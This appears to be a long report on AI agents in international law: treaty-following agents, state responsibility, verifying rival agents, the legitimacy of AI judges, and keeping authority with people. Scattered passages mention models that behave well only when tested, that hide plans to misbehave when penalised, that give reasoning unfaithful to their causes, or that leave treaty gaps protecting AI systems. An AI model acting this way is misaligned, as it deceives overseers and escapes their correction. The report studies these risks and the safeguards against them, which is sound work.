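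Those decisions could also influence the tribunal. Under the Vienna Convention, later practice counts in interpreting a treaty if it shows that the parties agree on what a term means. If B doesn't object to the first 200 disabled servers, A's lawyers will argue that B has accepted the narrow reading. The article suggests that a treaty could direct agents to rely primarily on how other treaty-following agents have applied that treaty. This would make their readings more consistent and harder for outsiders to manipulate, but it would make the agents' past decisions the main authority for their future ones.

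Manipulation is a concern for the third step because someone can fake the evidence. The article cites 2025 studies of the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. Leading chatbots repeated false narratives in at least 33% of subsequent tests. The campaigns identified in the article are mainly political propaganda like this, but the same method could be used to spread false records of how states apply a treaty. A and B could reduce the danger by letting agents consult only an authenticated archive.

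The agents may also favour their own governments. According to the article, states are unlikely to deploy agents that ignore national interests when several readings are defensible. Each agent checks only its own side's conduct, so A's agent would read "critical infrastructure" narrowly when A wanted to disable a server, and B's agent would do the same for B. The ban would then protect very little, even if both governments had wanted strong protection for their own hospitals.

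One remedy in the article is a human tribunal that rules on hypothetical cases in advance. If the tribunal had considered a shared hospital server before that night, the agent could have followed its ruling. The parties could also require agents to refuse whenever A and B are known to disagree about a term. That would return the choice to people, but it would reward extreme claims, since B could protect every computer in the country by declaring them all critical.

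Someone also has to choose the method of interpretation. Kolt and colleagues list options such as following the text closely or giving more weight to its purpose, and they doubt that AI systems can yet make the complex value judgments that some methods require. The Vienna Convention combines text and purpose without a formula for weighing them, so two developers could follow it and still build agents that treat the hospital server differently.

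### Who answers for the agent?

If A's agent breaks the treaty, B will want to hold A responsible. Under the UN International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, a state answers for its organs, such as its army or ministries, and for others to whom it gives governmental authority. It also answers for people who act on its instructions or under its control, and for conduct it later adopts as its own.

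These rules assume that people are acting. The Commission's commentary requires "some action or omission by a human being or group". *Treaty-Following AI* emphasizes the word "some". On that reading, a person's decision to deploy the agent and give it a goal might be enough. Other lawyers think the present law does not extend that far. If they are right, A might be responsible only for failing to take reasonable care to prevent harm to B.

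The article also argues that A has effective control of its agent because A supplies the computing power and can shut the agent down at any moment. This argument seems weaker. In the Nicaragua case, the contras' dependence on American support was not enough to show that the United States had effective control of particular operations. A government that could have stopped its agent during those forty seconds, but had no idea what it was doing, is in a similar position. The article replies that being able to halt an operation immediately gives more control than threatening to withhold weapons later.

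Treating the agent as part of a state organ avoids this problem, because a state is responsible for its organs even when they exceed their instructions. Better still, the treaty could provide that everything a party's agents do counts as the act of that party. This would also rule out the argument, which a sophisticated agent might make, that the ban doesn't apply to it because treaties bind states and it is not a state.

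The article rejects making agents legal persons under international law. Legal personhood would separate the agent from the government that deployed it, but the treaty's purpose is to commit that government.

Making A responsible for a breach doesn't guarantee that its agents will refuse to take part. A could divide an operation among twenty agents, each of which correctly finds its own step lawful, even though the whole operation breaks the treaty. The right clause would still make A responsible for the operation, but no agent would have refused its step.

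### Can the other side check?

B also needs to know that A is really using treaty-following agents. Governments dislike letting a rival's inspectors into their networks, and this has undermined arms control agreements before. Under the proposal, B would have less need to monitor what A's officials order, because the agents would refuse unlawful orders. But B would have to verify the agents instead.

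Inspectors could compare a model running in A's data centres with an approved copy, or monitor electricity use for signs of calculations that don't appear in the agent's written reasoning. A could still run other agents in a hidden data centre or through a private company. The approved model might also behave well only when it detects a test, as some models have done in experiments. A will also want to update the model, so B would have to repeat the checks for each new version.

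The article also suggests connecting all the agents to a certified server, which would compare random samples of their legal judgments with those of an independent AI. This would help catch an agent that ignores the treaty altogether. In the hospital case, though, a disagreement between A's agent and the independent AI would show only that the term is disputed. If the parties automatically accepted the independent AI's answer, they would give it the final say over the treaty. They would then have to agree on who builds that AI, which could be as difficult as agreeing on a judge.

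### What administrative law offers

*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) draws on American administrative law, which governs agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency, for safer ways to delegate to AI. Congress gives these agencies power because they know more about their fields than legislators do, and then has to control bodies whose work it can't fully follow. People who delegate to AI have a similar problem. Caputo suggests that an AI could work out the technical details while an accountable person accepts or rejects the result. He calls his analysis preliminary, and his examples are domestic, such as setting the level of risk at which a company must test its AI system thoroughly.

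One lesson Caputo draws is to keep mandates narrow. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and must be explicit when it delegates a question of major importance. Caputo would reserve some matters for people or for close human supervision, possibly including military use of autonomous AI. States can write such limits into a treaty, but holding an institution to them is harder. The agreement that created the World Trade Organization reserved authoritative interpretation for member governments, but the organization's dispute panels and Appellate Body came to do much of the interpreting.

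In the United States, courts check whether agencies stay within their mandates. They used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, but the Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024. Caputo explains that the Court thought the practice gave agencies too much autonomy. A's agent would have more autonomy than those agencies ever had, because no court would check whether its reading of its mandate was even reasonable before it disabled the server.

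Agencies must also give reasons. Courts check whether an agency considered the evidence and whether its stated reasons are the real ones, rather than a justification made up afterwards. A judge can do this without being an expert in air pollution. An AI agent could give reasons for every decision, which most foreign ministries don't do, but it is much less certain that those would be its real reasons. *Treaty-Following AI* cites research in which models' written reasoning left out what had influenced their answers. In other experiments, developers penalised models for writing down plans to misbehave, and the models learned to hide the plans.

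Caputo hopes that better tools for examining a model's internal workings will eventually reveal more about its reasons than anyone can learn about an official's. Meanwhile, A and B could run a cruder test that doesn't depend on the agent's stated reasons. They could swap the two countries in a case, as Abboud and colleagues did, and check whether the agent's judgment changes. If it finds hospital servers critical only when they belong to its own side, its explanation doesn't matter much.

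Review between states is also weaker because those harmed can't bring a case themselves. In the United States, people and companies harmed by an agency's decision can often sue. Only states can be parties to cases at the International Court of Justice (ICJ), so the hospital would have to persuade B's government to bring one. B might refuse because its own agents disable servers in A.

American agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and consider public comments, which can provide knowledge the agencies lack. A hospital administrator could have told the negotiators how many clinics rent space on shared servers. Treaty negotiators often work in private, but nothing prevents them from publishing a draft and asking for comments.

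A bad delegation is also harder to correct in a treaty than in a statute. Congress can rewrite a statute without the agency's consent, but a state generally can't change a treaty unless the other party agrees, and a government that benefits from an agent's misreading has little reason to agree.

A and B could write many of the missing checks into their treaty. They could accept the ICJ's jurisdiction over disputes about the treaty, let hospitals complain to an independent panel, and have that panel review a sample of the agents' decisions. If the panel had time to review only 1,000 of an agent's 100,000 decisions a year, it would do well to start with those in which the agent's reading favoured its own government.

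## Would decisions made by an AI be legitimate?

A treaty can make an AI's ruling legally binding, but the government that loses may still ask why it should obey. Legitimacy is the right to make decisions that others have reason to accept, as distinct from the power to make them. Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, call this the normative sense. In the sociological sense, an institution is legitimate if people widely believe it has this right. An AI could have one kind of legitimacy without the other, since governments might trust a biased model or reject a good one.

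Legitimacy matters most to the losing side, because anyone will follow a ruling they agree with. People who live under a legitimate institution have what Buchanan and Keohane call a content-independent reason to comply, which holds whatever they think of a particular ruling. For example, a club member who agreed to the club's rules has a reason to follow even a silly rule. An institution doesn't have to be fully just to be legitimate. Governments disagree about what justice requires, so if they supported only institutions they considered fully just, they would hardly ever support the same one.

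In the case of the rebel army that shot its prisoners in a village across the border, the government that armed the rebels (the sponsor) and the state where the village lies (the claimant) agree about the facts but not the law. The sponsor is responsible for the killings under the overall control test but not under the effective control test. An AI rules that the overall control test applies and that the sponsor must pay compensation. Does the sponsor have a reason to pay, even if it thinks the AI chose the wrong test?

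### Consent

The simplest answer is that the sponsoring government must pay if it agreed to let the AI decide. Bodansky (1999), in *The Legitimacy of International Governance*, distinguishes specific consent, such as letting a court hear one particular dispute, from general consent, such as accepting its jurisdiction in advance. If the two governments agreed after the killings on the model, the question and the evidence, the sponsor has little reason to object to the ruling. If they instead agreed ten years earlier to accept an AI's rulings on all future disputes, they consented to a procedure without knowing which model would be used or what it would decide.

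States occasionally give consent this open-ended. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer lets two-thirds of its members adjust the limits on harmful chemicals for all parties, provided they include a majority of developed countries and a majority of developing countries.

Buchanan and Keohane argue that the consent of states isn't enough to make an institution legitimate. A dictatorship that abuses its citizens has no legitimate authority to pass on to an AI. A poor democracy may sign because it can't afford to stay out, as they think happens with the World Trade Organization. Consent also weakens with every step between the voters and the decision. With an AI, voters would elect a parliament, the parliament would approve a treaty creating a secretariat, and the secretariat would choose a model that a company had trained. They still presume that an institution is illegitimate without the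 *ongoing* consent of democratic states that respect their citizens' rights. For an AI, this could mean asking the parties to approve each new version of the model.

Besson (2016), in *State Consent and Disagreement in International Law-Making*, justifies consent by the reasonable disagreement among democratic states, and denies that consent is what makes international law legitimate. On this view, an AI that chose one control test for the whole world would override the disagreement that makes consent important. The sponsor and the claimant can agree to be bound by the AI's choice, but not on behalf of the other 191 UN members.

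### A fair procedure

The sponsor might also accept the ruling because the procedure was fair. It would want a hearing, reasons for the ruling, some representation among those who decide, and a way to contest the result.

An AI could give both sides a full hearing, since it can read everything they file and respond to every argument. Unlike with a human court, the parties could also check whether an argument mattered by rerunning the case without it and seeing whether the ruling changes. If the ruling stays the same whichever of a party's arguments is removed, the AI may not have really considered them, though the party may also just have had a weak case.

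Representation is a harder problem. Under the ICJ's Statute, the states that elect the judges should ensure that the bench as a whole represents the world's principal legal systems. A single model represents no one in this sense, and the models on a panel may all have the same leanings, as the experiments with UN votes and appointments suggested.

Buchanan and Keohane put most weight on contestation. They want outsiders, such as campaign groups, scholars and legislatures, to be able to challenge both an institution's individual decisions and the standards by which people judge it. They also want institutions to justify their important policies publicly and give outsiders the information needed to challenge them. If insiders keep withholding this information, outsiders can assume the worst, like the buyer of a used car whose seller won't let a mechanic inspect it.

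The operator of an AI judge would therefore have to publish its instructions, its test results and the record of each case. Letting outsiders run the model would reveal more, but the sponsor's lawyers could then try 5,000 versions of their brief on it and file the one that wins most often. This would unfairly favor the side with more computing power. The operator could give access to independent testers and keep it from parties with a pending case, but then governments would have to trust the testers.

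### Good results

An institution can also earn support through what it achieves. Buchanan and Keohane look for three things: it doesn't persist in violating basic human rights, it brings benefits that no feasible alternative would clearly exceed, and its conduct matches its own announced procedures and goals. They don't treat these as strict conditions. The more of them an institution meets, and the better it meets them, the stronger its claim.

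An AI's decisions could be legitimate between states that have no other way to settle a dispute, but not between states that have a good court available. If both governments accept the ICJ's jurisdiction, the AI has to be at least roughly as good as fifteen experienced judges. But many disputes never reach a court because one side refuses to go to The Hague. If that side would accept an AI, perhaps because it expects to lose less face, a mediocre ruling might still be better than thirty more years of dispute.

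### Raz's argument applied to an AI

Probably the best argument for obeying an AI comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In his service conception, which he revisits and defends in *The Problem of Authority*, an authority exists to serve the people under it. It is justified when they would act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by following their own judgment. For example, a patient who wants to get well usually has a better chance if they take what the specialist prescribes.

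Suppose a ministry's lawyers get 60 of 100 legal questions right and a model gets 80 right. If the ministry always follows the model, it will be right 80 times. If it overrules the model whenever its lawyers disagree, it will be right only 60 times. So unless the lawyers can tell which of the model's answers are wrong, the ministry benefits only if it lets those answers replace its own judgment. Raz thinks authority works this way in general. A government that accepts a court's jurisdiction likewise agrees to follow the court's judgments, even those it thinks are wrong.

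Governments already have reasons to keep their promises, avoid unlawful harm and end disputes before they turn into wars. An AI might help them do all three.

An AI would decide cases quickly. Bosnia sued under the Genocide Convention in 1993 and got its judgment in 2007. An AI might rule within days of receiving the last document, when more of the victims' families would still be alive to receive compensation.

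An AI could also be consistent. A government that considers arming a militia can't be sure which control test a future tribunal will apply. If one AI heard every such case and always applied the same test, governments would know the consequences in advance.

A case before an international court can cost millions in legal fees, which a rich state can easily afford. A poor state with a good claim may drop it or settle for too little. Cheap proceedings would help poor states the most.

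Finally, an AI has no nationality. In a 2005 study of ICJ votes, Eric Posner and Miguel de Figueiredo found that judges tend to favour the states that appoint them. The Court's rules also let a state with no judge of its own nationality on the bench choose one for its case, which makes sense mainly if states expect nationality to matter.

Some of these benefits don't require an AI to decide anything. A poor state could use a model to write its brief and still argue before human judges, which would save most of the legal fees. States could end the uncertainty over control by agreeing on one test in a treaty. A model can also treat countries unequally even though it has no nationality, as the country-swapping experiments showed. Its bias may be easier to measure than a judge's, but it would affect every case, while the biases of judges from fifteen countries partly offset one another.

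### Matters that people should decide for themselves

Raz's argument for authority applies only where acting on the right reasons matters more than deciding for oneself. For example, an algorithm might choose your spouse better than you would, but that doesn't give it authority over whom you marry.

Many international matters easily meet this condition. If two postal services disagree about whether a deadline falls on a Friday or a Monday, hardly anyone cares who decides, as long as someone does. Buchanan and Keohane make a similar point about choosing which side of the road to drive on. An AI could settle thousands of such questions without much loss.

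The choice between control tests is different because it determines when a government must answer for killings it didn't order, and states make customary law partly by arguing over such questions. If an AI settled them, governments would have less say in making the law that binds them. That could be a loss even if the AI chose the better test. But deciding for oneself is valuable for a people that governs itself, so a military junta that has never held an election can't easily claim to lose as much.

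It can also be hard to know when an authority passes Raz's test. Kirby, in *The Service Conception*, asks whether people must also reliably believe that the authority serves them better than their own judgment would. If they must, an AI that does serve governments better would lack authority until they had good evidence of it. A foreign ministry can collect such evidence on filing deadlines but not on the control tests, because governments disagree about what a correct answer to those would be.

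Critics also object that Raz's test would count too many rulers as legitimate. Scott Hershovitz, in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*, argues that it doesn't capture what makes a democratic government legitimate. According to *The Limits of Razian Authority*, he objects that the test doesn't rule out rational, expert dictators. Rondel (2012), in *Raz on Authority and Democracy*, likewise argues that good outcomes can't fully explain democratic authority. An AI judge would be a clearer case of this problem than any human dictator, since it might actually have the expertise that dictators only claim to have.

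A defender of Raz could answer that his condition about deciding for oneself already excludes many of these cases. That seems right, but governments would also disagree about which matters the condition covers, and it would be odd to let the AI decide the limits of its own authority.

### Accuracy without an agreed answer

The case for an AI depends on its getting more answers right, which is difficult to show when institutions disagree about values. In Bodansky's example from chemical safety, scientists can estimate what exposure would give one person in a million cancer. But choosing one in a million as the limit, instead of one in a thousand or none, is a policy decision that measurement can't settle.

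An AI could study past conflicts and estimate how many killings each control test would leave without a responsible state. It might also estimate how often the looser test would blame governments for crimes they tried to prevent. It would still have to decide how many governments it is acceptable to blame wrongly in order to stop one from escaping responsibility. In 1998 the environmental law group Earthjustice accused a World Trade Organization panel of creating new rules, which it thought only governments answerable to the people affected could legitimately do. The sponsor could raise the same objection to the AI's choice of test.

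One reply is that human judges can't show that their value judgments are accurate either. States could also choose the values themselves and leave the AI a question it could answer. For instance, they could write into a treaty that the AI should prefer the test under which fewer crimes go uncompensated.

This works well if the states can agree on such a clause. If they can't, accuracy no longer justifies anyone's decision, so legitimacy has to come from consent and fair procedure. Human judges then have an advantage, because states elected them to make this kind of choice and know roughly what views they hold.

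### Reasons, causes and accountability

It is uncertain whether a model's stated reasons produced its ruling, but the same is true of judges to some extent. How much this matters depends on what the reasons are for. Buchanan and Keohane want public justifications so that critics can check whether they are convincing and consistent with the institution's own standards, which critics can do without knowing what caused the decision. If the AI argues that armed groups with a chain of command resemble regular armies, the sponsor's lawyers can attack that argument whether or not it produced the ruling.

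Eugene Volokh, an American law professor quoted in Kolt (2026), *Superintelligence and Law*, bases legitimacy only on the reasons given for a decision. If software could regularly write more persuasive opinions than human judges, he argues, people should in principle accept it as a judge. But persuasiveness is a risky test for a model, since Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people as well as true ones.

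Reasons also help governments predict how the AI will rule in the next case. If the AI cited chains of command but was actually influenced by the sponsor's bad reputation, a popular government that arms a similar militia may get a different ruling, and the published reasons would have misled everyone who planned around them.

A related objection is that nobody can hold an AI to account. Buchanan and Keohane divide accountability into standards, information about whether someone has met them, and the ability to penalize failure. States can write standards for an AI as easily as for a judge. Information may be easier to get about an AI than about a judge, because testers can give it the same case a thousand times. Caputo cites research suggesting that algorithms are often easier to explain and correct than people.

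A model is hard to sanction because it has no salary or reputation to lose. But ICJ judges also face few sanctions, by design, because a judge who fears punishment isn't independent. States could make the operator pay for serious errors or replace the model. I would therefore not base the case against AI judges on the difficulty of punishing them.

A bigger problem is who would have the power to correct the model. Buchanan and Keohane point out that the World Bank has long been highly accountable, but to its largest donors. A company that runs an AI judge would similarly answer to its shareholders and its home government. A small claimant country with no influence over either would gain nothing from the company's ability to retrain the model quickly.

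### Decisions that people cannot follow

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher worries about rule by algorithms whose workings people can't understand. He holds that legitimate public decisions require procedures that people can take part in and understand. If officials rely on systems too complex for this, the procedure may be illegitimate even when the decisions are good.

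The objection becomes more serious as the AI gets better. Suppose a model chooses the overall control test after comparing 40,000 incidents in ways no lawyer could reproduce, and then writes a clear ten-page opinion. The sponsor can follow the opinion, but it isn't the full basis for the ruling. If the developer limits the model to arguments that people can check, the sponsor can contest the whole basis for the ruling, but the model loses some of the ability that justified using it.

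This may be a good trade for many legal questions. Lawyers have explained both control tests in a few dozen pages, and it isn't obvious that a sound choice between them needs anything more complicated. People also rely on decisions they can't follow, such as an engineer's certification of an aircraft, but passengers and engineers agree that the aircraft should stay in the air. The sponsor and the claimant have no such shared aim.

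Kolt describes how the problem could spread from single rulings to the law as a whole. He considers AI agents far more capable than people, a possibility he thinks is worth preparing for. Such agents might change rules faster than anyone could learn them, set standards of care that no human could meet, or reason in forms that only other AI systems could read. Such law would fail some traditional requirements of the rule of law, including that rules be stable, public and possible to obey.

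States could partly guard against this by limiting how often an AI may change its reading of a treaty, say to once every five years, and by requiring notice of any change. The law would adapt somewhat more slowly, but ministries could plan around it.

### Law with human authors

Kolt also suggests that AI lawmakers would challenge theories that base the legitimacy of legal institutions on their human origins. He raises this in his abstract but doesn't develop it, which leaves open why human origins should matter.

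One possible objection to the legitimacy of an AI's decisions is based on self-government. People have a special reason to accept rules that they or their representatives made. If humans write the treaty that appoints the AI, that partly answers the objection. But if the AI interprets the treaty for thirty years, it will have made most of the detailed rules itself. Human courts also develop rules this way, but their judges at least belong to the community that lives under those rules.

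Another reason is that human judges have to live with the law they make, while an AI doesn't, at least not in the same way. An AI could even have an interest in the outcome. Kolt warns that AI agents might write or enforce rules that apply to AI agents. His example is the document that guides Anthropic's Claude models, because earlier Claude models supplied some of the draft text. An AI judge could face this conflict if a state denied responsibility for an attack by its own AI agent, since the judge would have to decide whether another AI was under the state's effective control. The parties could reserve such cases for human judges, much as a judge steps aside from a case involving a relative.

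Posner defends a different human quality, the willingness to depart from rules. Law students apply rules rigidly, as the models in his experiments did, but he asked his audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" If not, judges' departures from the rules may be part of what makes them good judges. In international law, the Yugoslavia tribunal's overall control test began as a departure from ICJ precedent.

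Departures from the rules can also be unfair, as when sympathy swayed the federal judges in the war crimes experiment. A government with a terrible reputation might therefore prefer a formalist AI, and that preference would be reasonable when the government is in the right. Judges' freedom to depart from the rules is easier to defend when they do so openly and explain why, as the Tadić judges did, than when sympathy quietly affects the result.

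According to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner wants a person to decide even cases so close that either result is defensible, so that others can dispute the choice. An AI's choice might be just as fair, but when a person decides, others can question that person's judgment, publish a dissent or elect someone with different views next time. I find this reasoning convincing for the choice between control tests, where later debate helps to shape the law, but much less so for a disputed invoice.

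### Is informal reliance worse?

Suppose the sponsor and the claimant take their dispute to the ICJ. Several judges privately ask an AI model which legal test applies and adopt its answer. The ruling is the same as before, but neither government agreed to let an AI make it.

This is clearly worse on consent than a treaty that names the AI, because the sponsor accepted the jurisdiction of elected judges who would form their own views. It's also worse on procedure, because the sponsor can't point out an error in an analysis it doesn't know exists. And it fails the requirement that an institution follow its announced procedures. The Quebec court made a similar objection to the care home award.

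Two arguments support letting judges consult an AI model. Judges have always relied on clerks whom no state approved, and Buchanan and Keohane accept that voters can't authorise everything officials do. Judges also remain free to reject the model's answer, whereas a treaty could bind two governments to a bad one. This second argument no longer holds if judges never use that freedom.

*The Concept of Legitimacy in International Law* (Bodansky, 2007) recommends looking at how much authority an institution has, what type it is and which issues it covers. This helps to separate cases of undisclosed reliance on AI. Such reliance is most serious for judges, arbitrators and treaty-body experts, because others accept their decisions on the understanding that they made them personally. A legal adviser who does not disclose relying on a model misleads only the minister, who can ask how the adviser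 reached the conclusion and get a second opinion.

Disclosure would repair much of the damage to legitimacy. If the ICJ announced how its judges use AI and states kept bringing cases without objecting, their silence would begin to look like consent. Some environmental treaties already treat silence similarly, with technical amendments binding every party that doesn't object in time. But Bodansky notes that the government usually decides whether to object, so new rules can take effect without a vote in parliament. Foreign ministries could accept the Court's use of AI in the same way, and voters might not hear about it until their country lost a case.

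### What people accept

Sociological legitimacy matters a great deal to international courts because they have no police to enforce their judgments. Tom Tyler's research, which Bodansky cites, suggests that people obey the law partly because they believe it is legitimate, although other scholars have questioned attempts to prove this link.

Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia tested how ordinary people view AI courts in *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022). In two experiments, participants considered proceedings before an AI judge less fair than those before a human judge. The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing and gave a decision that people could interpret. In some circumstances, participants considered the AI proceeding no less fair than a human one.

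Their doubts were mostly about whether the AI would be accurate and thorough, and less about whether it would understand the person in front of it. If that is right, people should become more willing to accept AI judges as models improve. But greater accuracy and thoroughness wouldn't settle whether those judges have the right to rule, and several of the objections above would remain.

These participants were members of the public judging domestic proceedings. Officials may react differently, particularly after losing. The share of US federal judges who have used AI in their work is also weak evidence of whether officials would accept its decisions, because a judge can find AI useful for research and still refuse to let it decide.

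A better survey would give legal advisers from many foreign ministries the same ruling on a border dispute and tell half of them that an AI had made it. Some would read that their own country had won, others that it had lost. Researchers would ask the advisers whether they would recommend that their minister comply. The answers from the losing side would be the most useful, especially if the survey also varied whether the country had agreed to the AI in advance. Data on actual choices would be even better. The American Arbitration Association could publish how often the second party agrees to its AI Arbitrator when the first party proposes it. This would show how often companies accept an AI's draft when they have money at stake and could use a human arbitrator instead.

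## Could states take the authority back, and what would keep it with people?

The United States has taken authority back from two international courts, both staffed by people. It stopped one from hearing cases and withdrew from part of the other's jurisdiction, each time using a formal power it had kept. A government that wanted to stop relying on an AI model might have no such power.

### Blocking appointments at the World Trade Organization

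A member of the World Trade Organization (WTO) that accuses another of breaking trade rules can ask a panel to decide the dispute. Until 2019, either side could appeal on points of law to the seven-person Appellate Body. Its ruling bound both governments unless all WTO members, including the winner, agreed to reject it.

Appointments to the Appellate Body also needed everyone's agreement, so one government could block them. The United States blocked one reappointment in 2016 and every appointment from 2017 on, according to *U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear* (2020). An appeal needs three judges, but only one remained after two judges' terms ended on December 10, 2019.

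American officials argued that the Appellate Body had taken powers governments never gave it. In a 121-page report, the US Trade Representative accused it of ignoring deadlines, deciding questions of fact and insisting that panels treat its past rulings as binding precedent. The United States still makes this argument. In November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, to start filling the body's vacancies, and the United States refused. It was the group's 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

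The blockade also lets a losing government stop a panel ruling. A ruling cannot take effect while an appeal is pending, so the government can appeal to a body that can't hear the case. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) reports a WTO official's count of 25 such appeals.

The United States has made such an appeal itself. *Into the Void* (Naidu, 2026) explains that in January 2026 a panel ruled against tax credits under the US Inflation Reduction Act that rewarded the use of domestic products. The United States appealed in the same month that it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time, according to *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026).

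Other members built a replacement within months. In April 2020 the European Union and eighteen others set up the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA), in which three arbitrators from a pool of ten hear appeals between participants. The United States has not joined, but the MPIA now has 62 members, which account for 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*.

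The MPIA had resolved only two appeals by March 2026. But in *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*, the WTO's director-general argues that the MPIA's main achievement is its members' promise not to appeal into the void against each other.

Governments also kept bringing cases, filing 55 since 2019, according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). But a complainant can no longer be sure of a final ruling. Comerma (2026), in *Litigating Rivalry*, expects this to make governments choose their cases more carefully and rely more on bargaining power, which favours large economies.

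### Leaving the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction

The United States accepted the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction in a 1946 declaration, which it promised not to end without six months' notice. On April 6, 1984, it told the UN that the declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states, effective immediately. Nicaragua sued three days later over American support for the contras.

In *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984), the International Court of Justice held by eleven votes to five that the United States had to respect its own notice period. The court also found, by fourteen votes to two, that it had jurisdiction under a 1956 treaty of friendship between the two countries, so Nicaragua could have brought part of its case even if the United States had given notice in time.

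In October 1985 the United States ended the declaration altogether. It would still appear before the Court if a treaty required it or if both sides agreed to bring a case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects ‘Compulsory’ World Court Jurisdiction* (1985). But it could no longer sue other states under their declarations. The withdrawal didn't stop Nicaragua's case either, and the Court ruled against the United States in 1986. Nicaragua dropped its claim for reparations in September 1991, according to the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*.

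After the United States withdrew its declaration accepting the ICJ's compulsory jurisdiction, 45 states still had declarations in force, and by early 2026 there were 75. The ICJ's system therefore continued after a state left, whereas at the WTO a single state was able to stop appeals for all members.

### When the authority is only a habit

Neither method would work well against informal reliance on AI, as the table shows.

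| | Appellate Body | ICJ declaration | Informal reliance on a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a government can stop | Refuse to appoint judges | Give notice | Ban the model and enforce the ban |
| Who loses the service | Every WTO member | Mainly the state that leaves | Mainly the state that stops |
| Who can do the work instead | Trade lawyers and former judges | Negotiators, or the ICJ if both sides agree | Staff who can still work unaided |

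Suppose a foreign minister discovers that the legal department signs whatever a model drafts. Because no declaration gave the model this role, the minister has none to terminate. The minister can ban the model, but can't easily tell whether an adviser consulted a chatbot at home. And if old memos don't record which parts a model wrote, the ministry won't know which of its legal positions to review.

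WTO members could replace the Appellate Body quickly because people who knew the work were still available. *Appeals after the Appellate Body* (Pahis, 2024) describes a dispute over medicines between the European Union and Türkiye, which had not joined the MPIA. The two sides arranged their own appeal and chose the arbitrators partly from former Appellate Body members. The arbitrators issued their award 90 days after the appeal. If a model had written the WTO's appeal rulings for fifteen years, there might have been nobody with recent experience of writing one.

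New people can also change what their predecessors built. Pahis finds that the first two appeal awards departed from Appellate Body precedent. In a dispute over frozen fries, the arbitrators were more willing than the Appellate Body had been to accept a national authority's reading of an ambiguous rule, which was in line with earlier American arguments. This gives some reason to think that a model's readings of the law need not outlast the model, but the arbitrators could depart from the old rulings because they could analyse the treaty for themselves.

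A state also loses more by giving up AI when its rivals keep using it. The United States gained something from its blockade, since it can now prevent rulings against it from taking effect. A trade ministry that gives up AI regains control of its own work, but its negotiators then face opponents who can analyse a new proposal overnight. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours summarises the thesis of Kulveit and colleagues as saying that the first users of AI succeed and their competitors copy them. By the time officials want to change course, they may not understand the systems well enough to do so.

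A ministry that stops using an AI model may still receive the model's reasoning from others. If a secretariat, the governments that write to it and the experts who advise it all use the same model, one government's ban affects only a small part of the record.

Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, New York State's chief AI officer, has seen something similar among students. In a panel discussion, Carnegie Council's *L'éthique des agents IA dans la gouvernance mondiale* (2026), she described receiving ten assignments that made the same arguments with the same examples in different words. She worries that countries' positions at the UN could converge similarly. Her evidence comes from the classroom, though, and governments have conflicting interests that students don't.

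### Who would have control instead?

A government could lose control over its legal decisions to the AI itself, to the company or state behind the AI, or to nobody in particular, and each case needs a different remedy.

A model might pursue aims that nobody gave it. In 2026 AI developers reported that some of their models had done things they weren't authorised to do. A model drafting a treaty on AI inspections might leave gaps that protect systems like itself. The experiments on UN votes, judgments and treaty drafts did not test for this, so they can't show how likely it is. A ministry could shut such a model down only if it noticed the problem. It can reduce the danger by letting the model write text for people to read, but not letting it send messages, file documents or change its own records.

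The company that trains a model can change its answers without asking the people who rely on them. After an update, a ministry's model might start to call "overall control" the dominant test, although it used to prefer "effective control". The company might not have intended this or even noticed. Its home government could also order it to alter the model or cut off foreign users.

Few states could avoid this dependence by training their own models. At a UN summit in July 2026, Anja Kaspersen of the engineering association IEEE warned that AI infrastructure remains concentrated in very few jurisdictions (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*).

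A cheaper option is to run a copy of an existing model on the ministry's own computers, so that no outsider can update it or take it away. The ministry has to pay for hardware and technicians, and the model's information about the law slowly goes out of date. Any biases from its training also remain. Several small states could share the expense, although they would then depend on whichever of them ran the computers.

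People can also lose control without anyone taking it. Suppose the model follows its instructions, the company is honest, and each official saves an hour a day, yet the institution adopts positions that no person in it has worked out or would have chosen. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of loss. It may be the hardest to reverse because nobody has done anything wrong. A government that catches a company manipulating its model can sue the company or switch to another, but here reformers would have to persuade officials to give up a useful tool.

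80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely this is. It lists the objection that AI systems could help people solve the problem, if those systems aren't scheming against them. For example, they might point out which decisions a ministry no longer examines. But someone would still have to judge that advice and act on it, which is hard for an institution that has lost the habit of doing either.

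Eduardo Albrecht, another speaker on the Carnegie Council panel, argues that if machines are taking over politics, citizens should have AI representatives that state their preferences. This could include the views of people whom diplomats seldom consult. It would also add another model whose builder could influence the outcome, and Albrecht co-founded a company that builds such representatives.

### Seven safeguards

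The committee of human rights experts that gets 1,000 draft decisions a year from its model could try to keep control in several ways.

A committee could have the model report the positions on a legal question without ranking them. Members would have to weigh the positions themselves, which takes time. The model would still choose which positions to include, but the committee could have its software shuffle their order for each reader and block requests to rank them. Even then, a member in a hurry could put the same question to a public chatbot.

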